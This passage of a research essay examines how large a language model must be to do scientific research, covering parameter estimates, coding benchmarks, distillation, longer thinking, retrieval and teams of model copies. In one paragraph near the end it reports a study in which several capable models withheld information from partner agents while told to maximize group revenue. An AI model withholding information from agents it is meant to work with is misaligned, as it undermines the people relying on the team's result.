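The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of them, including a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer is Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't believe this figure either, and take the size of the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable choices, and agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the size of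 closed models.

In the revised version, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative and the disputed step has no effect. He also cleaned up the questions with shared names and ambiguous answers, and increased the number of open-weight models used to fit the line to 93. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 15 trillion.

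| Questions | Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1 | Raised to zero | 9.7 |
| First version without 131 flagged questions | −1 | Kept | 1.5 |
| Revised | −1 | Raised to zero | 4.9 |
| Revised | −1 | Kept | 1.5 |
| Revised | 0 | None occur | 4.7 |

The revised questions account for much of the fall from 9.7 trillion, since the estimate is only 4.9 trillion even with the original scoring. But the choice of scoring rule still changes the estimate by a factor of three. Li chose no penalty because it leaves researchers fewer settings to adjust, a sensible reason that doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

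Removing the penalty also makes cautious models look smaller, because a refusal then counts the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines to answer when unsure, is estimated at 0.54 trillion parameters with no penalty and 1.5 trillion with a two-point penalty. Any estimate well above a trillion relies on very few open-weight models of that size.

The finding about time is much more reliable, because it comes from comparing models of known size, without extrapolating beyond them. In the revised version, scores at a fixed size rise by 0.09 points a month. Over 31 months, that is still only equivalent to making a model about 1.5 times larger.

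### What research needs to remember

Nobody has measured how much of a researcher's ability is memorized knowledge and how much is skill. A rough calculation can still show whether the knowledge alone would require a model the size of a brain.

A model that had to remember 1,000 bits about each of 200 million scientific papers would need to store 2×10^11 bits. That is about as much information per paper as 21 of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain. Storing it would take 10^11 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 4×10^12 at the junk-text rate of 0.05 bits per parameter. Even the higher number is 75 times smaller than Cotra's figure of 3×10^14, so if research needs a brain-sized model, storing the literature is unlikely to be the reason.

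Models recall the literature very unevenly, because few papers appear in the training text even 100 times. Li found that citation counts and a related measure explained only about a third of the variation in how many models recognized a given computer scientist. At least 86% of models recognized scientists with a very popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page, probably because tutorials and blog posts repeat their names. A model may therefore recall a field's standard methods well but not an obscure paper that already solved the problem at hand. A larger model would recall more such papers, though looking them up is often easier.

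Developers can also use better training text to replace trivia with useful knowledge, even if the amount a model can store per parameter is fixed. This may explain why specialist knowledge improved from one generation of Qwen models to the next on the *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, while Li found no improvement on his questions, many of which ask for facts like the founding years of minor institutions. Knowledge of the field is what matters for research, so a model could become a better researcher without remembering more facts in total.

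The evidence suggests that model size matters less for skills than for facts. Among 30 open-weight models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size explained 52% of the variation in those scores but 90% of the variation in scores on Li's test of facts. Much of the remaining variation in GPQA Diamond scores presumably comes from training, which developers can improve without adding parameters.

But these tests don't show how far research skill can be compressed. GPQA Diamond consists of short questions with known answers, and developers can train models on similar ones. Choosing a promising experiment or noticing that a result looks wrong may depend on having seen thousands of cases that no short procedure can replace. Such judgement would rely partly on memory, and it might compress much less than the ability to answer exam questions.

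## How small a model can be and still write software

Writing software is the part of engineering with the best evidence on model size, because a computer can grade the code. A programmer writes tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. With these tests, researchers can score thousands of attempts by models of any size at little cost. Writing software is also a large part of research labour. Scientists write programs to run simulations and analyse data, and much of the work on AI consists of writing and running code.

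### From autocomplete to Codex

Early coding models were small and only suggested what a programmer might type next. Cotra gives two examples. TabNine, trained in 2019, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about two million files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, from 2020, had about 0.37 billion parameters and learned from 1.2 billion lines of code.

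A year later, OpenAI tested whether a model could write a whole function from a description in English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained a family of models called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They also wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, and a model's answer counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem.

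| Codex parameters | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

These models had the same training data, so the table isolates the effect of size fairly well. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the single-attempt score by about nine percentage points, with no sudden jump. It also cut the loss on unseen code by about 26%, compared with the 16% Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text.

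Training data mattered as much as model size. GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters without the extra training on code solved almost none of the problems. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text was 8% GitHub code, did about as well as a Codex model 20 times smaller. Tabnine's largest free model matched a 12-million-parameter Codex model.

Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than even the largest Codex model. On APPS, a harder set of exercises, the model solved 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level problems on its first attempt. Each step added to its instructions, such as converting a text to lower case or removing every third character, cut its success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can usually program ten.

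### How later models overtook the curve

Smaller models soon reached the same scores. *CodeGen* (2022) describes a 6.1-billion-parameter model that scored close to the largest Codex model at half its size. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Replit scored 30.5%, higher than the largest Codex model. A 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama scored 69.5%.

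Extrapolating from the Codex results would have given far too high an estimate of the size needed to score 69.5%. Chen and colleagues found that scores followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of model size. Such a curve through their smallest and largest models reaches 69.5% at about 0.7 trillion parameters, and one through their two largest models reaches it at about 10 trillion. The model that scored 69.5% two years later was between 20 and 300 times smaller than these curves predict.

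Some of that progress may not have been real. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later developers could train their models on its problems or similar ones, deliberately or by accident. *SwiftEval* (2025) plots HumanEval scores against size for models with under 70 billion parameters and finds a nearly flat trend, with some small models doing as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT models.

### Small models on real software projects

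Engineers spend little of their time writing isolated functions. Most tasks start from an existing project, and the engineer has to work out which of its many files to change. SWE-bench Verified, a test from 2024, consists of 500 such tasks from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a reported problem that the project's programmers later fixed. The model starts with the code from before the fix and works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing the code. It solves the task if its code passes the tests for the real fix.

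One of the smallest models with a high score is Kolibri-1, which the German company Aleph Alpha released in October 2026. It scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, according to DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a record of new models. It has 78.1 billion parameters, of which 3.46 billion are active. Each of its 50 layers has 384 experts, six of which run for each token, and one more that always runs (Kumar, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, 2026). Gerke (2026), in *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte*, considers it better suited to servers than to desktop computers because of the memory needed to hold all the experts.

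SERA, which the Allen Institute for AI released in January 2026, is even smaller, with versions of 8 and 32 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SERA solved more than 55% of the tasks. This was presumably the larger version.

The next table adds larger open-weight models and scores on DeepSWE, a newer test of agents on software tasks. The figure for Solar Open 2 comes from its model card, *solar open2 250b*. The figures for Ergo, Amazon's December 2026 model, come from Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* and Computertrends' *AWS představo Ergo, vlastní AI model s otevřenými váhami* (2026).

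| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, larger version | 32 | 32 | over 55% | – |
| Kolibri-1 | 78 | 3.5 | 66.4% | – |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 | 15 | 70.4% | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125, plus a 51-billion lookup table | 6 | – | 58.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | – | 63.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | about 40 | – | 46.2% |
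| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 8 when reading, 16 when writing | – | about 74% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,020 | 42 | – | 71.9% |
| Ergo | 1,100 | 55 | – | 74.2% |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because developers run the test differently. DemandSphere lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 74% on DeepSWE, while Amazon's comparison gives it 71.2%.

The larger differences in score don't follow size closely. GLM-5.3-Flash beats the older GLM-5.2 by 17 points with less than half as many parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matches Ergo's score with half as many total parameters and less than a third as many active ones. Size does seem to help among the newer models, since those with more than 500 billion total parameters score 8 to 16 points higher than the two with fewer.

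Cotra's estimate of 3×10^14 parameters was for a model that could replace researchers. Ergo has about 270 times fewer parameters, and Kolibri-1 has nearly 4,000 times fewer. Scores on short repairs don't contradict the estimate, because those repairs are routine coding. Small models would contradict it only if they could also do the harder work of an engineer.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

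SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of that, for two reasons that Chen and colleagues had already run into with Codex.

OpenAI wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because its training data contained solutions to many published problems. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, and the correct fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. A model can therefore solve a task by reproducing a memorized fix. Even a small model could memorize the fixes. If each of the 500 fixes took as many as 10,000 bits to store, all of them would fit into 2.5 million parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

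Tests can also reject correct code. When Chen and colleagues turned functions from real projects into exercises, some descriptions left out details that the tests checked, so a correct solution could fail. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified require details that the problem report never mentions, such as the exact name of a new function. An engineer who knew only the report would fail such a task, while a model that had seen the original fix might pass. As the best models approach full marks, unfair tasks make up a growing share of those they still fail, so a higher score may mean that a model remembers more of the original fixes.

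SWE-rebench avoids most of the memory problem by regularly collecting new tasks. In early 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, solved 40.0% of its tasks in one attempt, against 51.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With five attempts per task, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 64.6% and Opus 4.6 solved 58.3%, according to AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* (2026). The five-attempt scores all fit a test of 48 tasks, which would mean that Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only three more than Opus 4.6. Still, the result suggests that the smaller model could find about as many of the fixes as Opus 4.6, but less reliably.

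### Comparing sizes within one family

Models from different developers differ in training data and methods as well as size. The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models that one developer trained in the same way, such as OpenAI's Codex models or the later Code Llama models. Among the Code Llama models specialized for Python, the one with 7 billion parameters scored 38.4% on HumanEval and the one with 13 billion scored 43.3%. With 100 attempts per problem, they scored 90.6% and 94.1%. The smaller model could therefore solve almost as many problems as the larger one, but it needed more attempts.

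Recent model families are harder to use, partly because models that share a name may not share training. According to DemandSphere, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash separately on its own 30 trillion tokens, although the name suggests a reduced copy of GLM-5.3.

Anthropic released three Claude 5.5 models within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't publish their sizes, so the only public clue is price per token, which is a rough guide because it includes the company's profit. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, the cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 39.2%. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%, and Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as Sonnet, scored 66.4%. If price reflects size at all, the smallest model did much worse than the other two, but the largest did no better than the middle one.

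The previous Haiku scored zero on the same test, so the smallest tier's score rose 39 points in one generation. Some of that gain may come from how Anthropic ran the test. Sonnet's score rose 60 points between versions, and DemandSphere suspects that the older Sonnet was not properly set up for the test.

### How small models learned to code

Developers can make a small model better at coding by training it on text that a larger model wrote, a method called distillation. The larger model attempts many programming tasks, and the developers keep the attempts that pass the tests. The small model then learns to predict the reasoning, commands and code in those attempts, token by token. This text is much better training data than most of GitHub because it shows the steps from problem to solution, while GitHub mostly contains finished code.

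A teacher can also help prepare other training data. Kumar writes that Aleph Alpha had two other companies' models rephrase web text for Kolibri-1 and used a third to label data so that it could filter out low-quality text. Aleph Alpha still trained Kolibri-1 from scratch, since that term means only that the parameters started out random, regardless of who or what wrote the training text.

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve through its own attempts at tasks that tests can grade. The model tries each task several times, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because the reward comes from the tests, a student model can become better than the teacher model it learned from.

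Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. In the Codex results, the 12-million-parameter model failed all 100 attempts on 91% of the problems, so it would have learned nothing from most of them. The 12-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on only 28%. A larger model can therefore learn from more problems at the start. Training a smaller model on a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning can have the same effect by raising its success rate.

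Chen and colleagues showed early on that suitable training can let a model write code as well as a much larger one. They collected 10,000 problems from programming contests and similar websites, and another 40,000 from real projects by recording each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. They had the largest Codex model attempt every problem 100 times and dropped the problems it never solved. They then trained Codex models on correct solutions to the rest, without reinforcement learning. This raised scores by an average of 6.5 points, and the resulting models did as well as ordinary Codex models 10 to 100 times their size.

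After five more years of such methods, a model with few active parameters can solve the kind of problem that Codex almost never could. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes a model with 80 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters. Its training ended with a stage devoted to reasoning and work as an agent. Within eight attempts, the model solved 82.9% of the programming-contest problems in part of a test called LiveCodeBench. The largest Codex model, with four times as many active parameters, solved 1% of the competition-level problems in APPS within 100 attempts. LiveCodeBench also includes easier problems, but that can't account for most of the gap.

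### Whether a large teacher counts

If a small model learns a skill from a large one, a network of its size can hold that skill, because the small model runs without the large one after training. But developers might not have been able to give the small model that skill without first building the large one. If only large models can work out how to do something new, and small models have to learn it from them, then the larger size is the one that matters for predicting when AI will first be able to do research.

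Even so, the known teachers are far below brain scale. The models that helped to prepare Kolibri-1's training text were a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, Mistral-NeMo with 12 billion and Qwen3-32B with 32 billion. All three have fewer total parameters than Kolibri-1. They may have learned from larger models, but the largest open-weight models have only a few trillion parameters. A minimum of 3×10^14 parameters for coding could hold only if an earlier teacher were about 100 times larger than Kimi K3. Nobody could have trained such a model in the usual way, given the data and computing power it would need.

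Coding models also learn from people, since programmers wrote the code on GitHub. Each programmer's brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so no coding model has learned to program without help from something brain-sized. This doesn't prevent models from replacing programmers, who also learn from one another. It may matter more for original research, where no teacher has the answer and nobody has written tests to check for it.

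A student may also learn only the kinds of work its training examples cover. If so, it should do well on familiar tests and fall behind on tasks that are longer or less like those examples.

### Where smaller models fall behind

Small models do worse in less familiar programming languages. IBM's Granite Code Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, scored 51.2% on HumanEval, far above the largest Codex model. But *SwiftEval* also tested it on problems in Swift, a language used mainly for Apple's devices, and it scored 12.1%. Its rank also fell from 33rd to 38th, so the lower score was not only because the Swift problems were harder for every model.

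Amazon's comparison of Ergo with closed models shows a similar pattern at a larger scale. Amazon used both public tests and private software tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026) reports the results for Opus 5.5 on the private tasks.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
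|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2% | 77.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4% | below Ergo | 85.3% | above Ergo |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2% | 63.3% | 66.4% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3% | 35.7% | 61.2% | 67.9% |

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's own.

On DeepSWE alone, Ergo looks slightly better than the leading closed models. On Amazon's private tasks, it failed more than twice as often as Opus 5.5, even though the tasks came from its developer's businesses. On Terminal-Bench Science, the closest of the four to research work, it solved about a third as many tasks as either closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of the closed models, so the gap could come from size, better training or both.

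A comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that training accounts for a good deal of such differences. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the two models predict unseen code almost equally well, with losses of 0.1559 nats per byte for Ergo before its final training and 0.1564 for Kimi. Yet Kimi leads by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap must come from something that the loss on code doesn't capture, probably the models' later training as agents.

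For many jobs, a cheaper model is still the better choice. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on Amazon's tasks, while Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much. Each additional task that Opus 5.5 solves therefore costs about $64. That is worth paying if an engineer would otherwise spend half a day finding and repairing the mistake, but not if a failed attempt is easy to spot and repeat.

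All the open models for which Amazon gives results score poorly on the hardest coding tests. On FrontierSWE v2, Ergo scored 31.5, GLM-5.3 30.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 29.3. Ergo and Kimi both scored about 24 on ProgramBench, even counting programs that are only almost right. All of these models have at least several hundred billion parameters, so a model the size of Kolibri-1 would probably do worse.

A working engineer's code also has to do more than pass tests. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, reject code that passes every test if it duplicates an existing function or makes the project harder to change later. The company Cognition designed its benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, to grade changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Much of small models' progress has come from training on tasks that automatic tests can grade, and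 this training does little to reward code that other people can maintain.

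## What can stand in for size: longer thinking, tools and many copies

A developer can make a trained model more capable without adding parameters by using more computing power on each task. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, look up facts, run programs, or work alongside many copies of itself. These methods affect how large a model must be to do a given piece of research.

### Longer thinking

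A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer at once, it makes only a few forward passes. If it writes out intermediate steps first, which developers call thinking or reasoning, each new token can build on the earlier ones, and a hard problem can get thousands of passes. A model with a tenth of the active parameters can write ten times as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic, so developers can choose between a larger model and longer thinking.

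Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking switched on and 41.7 with it off, according to *Exstill* (2026). The same paper cites the best-known comparison of inference compute with model size, in which Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) adds that the result depended on models specially trained to judge or revise answers and on matching the method to each problem's difficulty.

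Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found a similar ratio among much smaller models. They compared models with equal training compute and gave each the same compute for answering, so smaller models could make more attempts. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and 27 attempts made at least one correct guess 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model with 455 million parameters and two attempts. However, a user who needs one answer would still have to pick the right one out of the smaller model's 27 guesses.

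A comparison of larger models also suggests that longer reasoning can make up for smaller size. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scores 127.7. The Llama model answers without long reasoning and uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 79 times as many as gpt-oss-120b uses. Reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss-120b came out a year later and also benefited from better training.

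Longer thinking helps much more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of six leading models with far larger token budgets than usual. The last two columns of the table compare one long attempt with ten attempts that share the same total budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
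|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

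These scores also count a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. The FrontierMath result is rough because the sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is equivalent to solving just one or two more.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller thinking budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Better models may therefore gain more from thinking, which would make longer thinking a poorer substitute for size. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests this could happen because a larger model may produce more good candidate solutions and more useful intermediate steps, and judge its own work better. But the newer models' gains could also come from better training.

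Extra thinking can also fail to make up for a weaker model. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests ten models on interactive puzzles about space and movement. The most successful, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015, about 75 times as many, and solved 32% of the puzzles. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so GPT-6 Astra would need nearly 8 trillion active parameters to do as much arithmetic while thinking. The models that thought longest tended to do worst, though some models improved when the researchers raised their thinking effort. GPT-6 Astra thought more than twice as long on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest, while several weaker models spent almost the same effort on both.

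Larger models also keep an advantage when both large and small models reason at length. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) finds that the larger reasoning models in two families are consistently more accurate than the smaller ones. On the long documents in *LEAPS* (2026), raising the thinking limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped but was not enough to solve the tasks.

### Picking out the right answer

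If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance. Emadi points out that the user gets only one answer, so the system must also pick out a right answer when it has one, and the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. In his invented example, a cheap selector that picks correctly 65% of the time reduces the 89% to 58%. For about the same total cost, six attempts and a selector that picks correctly 95% of the time would give 70%.

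Voting is a simple way to choose among answers, but it can make results worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 101 attempts will then be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

A separate checker avoids this problem but can make its own mistakes. Emadi considers one that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 82% of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts it makes. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers will be right, because the 5% of wrong answers that the checker accepts greatly outnumber the right ones.

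With a perfect checker, the model in the last example would find a right answer after about a thousand attempts on average. Mathematics comes close to having such a checker, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Software tests can miss errors, and no automatic check can predict whether an experiment will be worth running. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which extra compute at answering time beats extra training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

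### Looking facts up and running programs

A model doesn't have to store a fact in its parameters if it can look the fact up. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the text the model reads. Emadi describes a study by Shao and colleagues in which a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens improved results on tasks that require knowledge.

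Memorizing a collection of that size would take very roughly 2 trillion parameters. At a loss of 1.9 nats, each token contains about 2.7 bits that a good model can't predict, and a parameter stores about 2 bits under good conditions. A research system can instead keep the same text on ordinary disks.

Retrieval helps most when a model lacks knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Retrieval from the literature raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model from Google, from 34.7 to about 49, but helped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 much less. Gemma 4 still scored below the four best models, so missing facts explained only part of the gap between them.

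*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) also finds larger gains for smaller models. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, each token in the searchable collection improved it as much as several training tokens. Below that ratio, retrieval was a poor substitute for training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) shows that even a well-trained model can benefit from searching its own training text, because training doesn't extract all the information in it.

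But a model has to be good enough to use what it finds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model that could answer 18.5% of the questions without help. Retrieved passages raised its score by 8 points on the questions it couldn't answer, but lowered it by 51 points on those it could. Its overall score fell by 3 points. Even when the passages were certain to contain the answer, it rose by only 4.2 points.

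Programs can replace calculation in the same way. A processor multiplies two nine-digit numbers in one operation, while a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^11 FLOP for each token of the answer and may still get it wrong. If the model writes a short program instead, the processor can do millions of multiplications without the model generating another token. It is hard to say in general how many parameters a tool can replace, because a calculator does almost all the work in one problem and none in another. Emadi warns that gains from tools on particular tasks don't establish a scaling law.

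### Many copies working together

Developers can also run many copies of a model on the same problem. The copies have the same parameters and differ only in the input they have processed and the random choices made while generating text.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran up to 128 copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Each copy could publish its findings as short messages in a shared store and search for those of other copies. The search favoured messages that other copies had cited.

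| Task | One copy | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching web documents | 38.1% | 65.3% | – |
| Proving theorems in algebra | 24.0% | 56.0% | just under 60% |
| Finding contradictions planted in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

Extra copies kept finding more contradictions in the manuals because they could divide up the reading. Theorem proving barely improved beyond 16 copies, even though a computer checked the proofs. The remaining theorems probably needed steps that the model almost never produced.

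A stronger model needed far fewer copies. Eight copies of Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet found 57.5% of the contradictions, a larger share than 128 copies of the small model found in collections half the size. On the web questions, four copies of Sonnet that didn't communicate scored 72%, while 16 cooperating copies of the small model scored 65%. Since Sonnet's size isn't public, these results don't show how many extra copies make up for having fewer parameters.

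How the copies communicate also affects their accuracy. Four copies of the small model scored 55% on the web questions when they used the shared store, compared with 38% when they worked separately. Qi and colleagues also tried a debate, in which every copy reads everything the others produce. Going from two copies to 16 increased the tokens used per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

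Other experiments show that teams can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same compute budget. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Teams generally stopped helping when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Qi and colleagues saw gains above that level, but they gave larger teams more compute instead of keeping the budget fixed.

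*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters consistently failed to benefit from more agents, but a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. This suggests that whether a small model benefits depends on its training and the design of the team as well as its size.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told models to maximize a group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they lost nothing by sharing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

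### A system's FLOP/s against the brain's

The number of copies running changes how a model's computing power compares with a brain's. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, it uses 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the central estimate for a brain. Ten thousand copies use 10^17 FLOP/s, as much as a hundred brains.

| Estimate of one brain's FLOP/s | One copy | 10,000 copies |
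|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 1 brain | 10,000 brains |
| 10^15 (central) | 0.01 brains | 100 brains |
| 10^17 (high) | 0.0001 brains | 1 brain |

The calculation leaves out attention and the arithmetic for reading documents, which can be a large part of an agent's work.

The result doesn't mean that the system resembles a hundred scientists. It writes a million tokens a second, as many as 200,000 people could read at five tokens a second each. Each copy runs at about 20 times human reading speed, so it uses 5×10^11 FLOP per subjective second. That is 1/2,000 of the central estimate for the brain and 1/20,000 of the 10^16 that Cotra thought a transformative model would need.

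Extra copies don't add distinct parameters. If the model in the example has a trillion parameters in total, the system of 10,000 copies still has only that trillion, 300 times fewer than Cotra's estimate. The system performs far more FLOP/s than one brain but has far fewer parameters. A hundred scientists, by contrast, each have their own synapses, shaped by different training and experience.

### One model or the whole system

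Human scientists also use libraries, computers and colleagues, so comparing a model that has a search engine and a code editor with an unaided brain would favour the model. It would be fairer to compare one agent and its tools with one scientist and theirs, or a large team of agents with a research institute.

Whether to measure a single model or the whole system also depends on the purpose. The whole system matters for predicting when automated research will become affordable, because someone has to pay for every copy, search and failed attempt. Cotra's parameter estimate is for a single model, so the comparable figure is the size of the smallest model that can do research as part of some system.

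That question has no useful answer without a limit on compute. A program that typed tokens at random would eventually produce any proof, and a perfect checker would recognize it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token proof would take about 10^500 attempts. Emadi proposes comparing systems by the total resources they need to reach a required quality, using only information they would have in real use. The systems therefore can't use a benchmark's answer key, and the total includes the resources needed to build the checker.

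With a budget of 10^17 FLOP/s, a developer could run 10,000 copies of a model with 50 billion active parameters or 100 copies of one with 5 trillion, each writing 100 tokens a second. The smaller model would probably be better for searching a huge literature or trying many variants of a program that tests can check, and the larger one for a long argument in which each step depends on the last and nobody can check the steps separately.

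### Ideas that more attempts don't supply

If each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens, the 10,000 copies in the example could make about 8.6 million attempts a day. With a perfect checker, they could expect to find an idea that turns up once in a million attempts within about three hours, but one that turns up once in a trillion attempts would take more than 300 years. When a model can't form an idea in practice, it may be because the idea would turn up far too rarely. A larger or better-trained model could help by making the idea more likely.

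Some problems also require information that thinking can't provide. Emadi gives the example of two quantities that rise and fall together. Either may cause the other, and both explanations can fit the existing measurements equally well. A system with only those measurements can't tell which explanation is right, however large its model or however long it reasons. It needs an experiment that changes one quantity, or other knowledge that rules out one explanation.

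A team of AI agents doesn't have to find a whole idea in one attempt, and large teams have already made new discoveries in mathematics. Suppose an idea consists of four steps, each of which the model finds once in a thousand attempts. Finding all four in the same attempt would take about a trillion attempts. If a checker can confirm each step and other copies of the model can build on it, about 4,000 attempts are enough. How well extra attempts can make up for a smaller model therefore depends heavily on whether the system can recognize partial progress. In mathematics, it can often prove a smaller result first, but in other research a promising step may look no different from a mistake until the whole project is finished.

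## How large today's leading models are

The leading language models grew rapidly until 2023, shrank for a year or two, and have since grown back to trillions of parameters. Developers can make up for a smaller size by training a model longer, letting it think longer or running more copies of it, so a model's size depends heavily on which option was cheapest when it was built.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4 and back down

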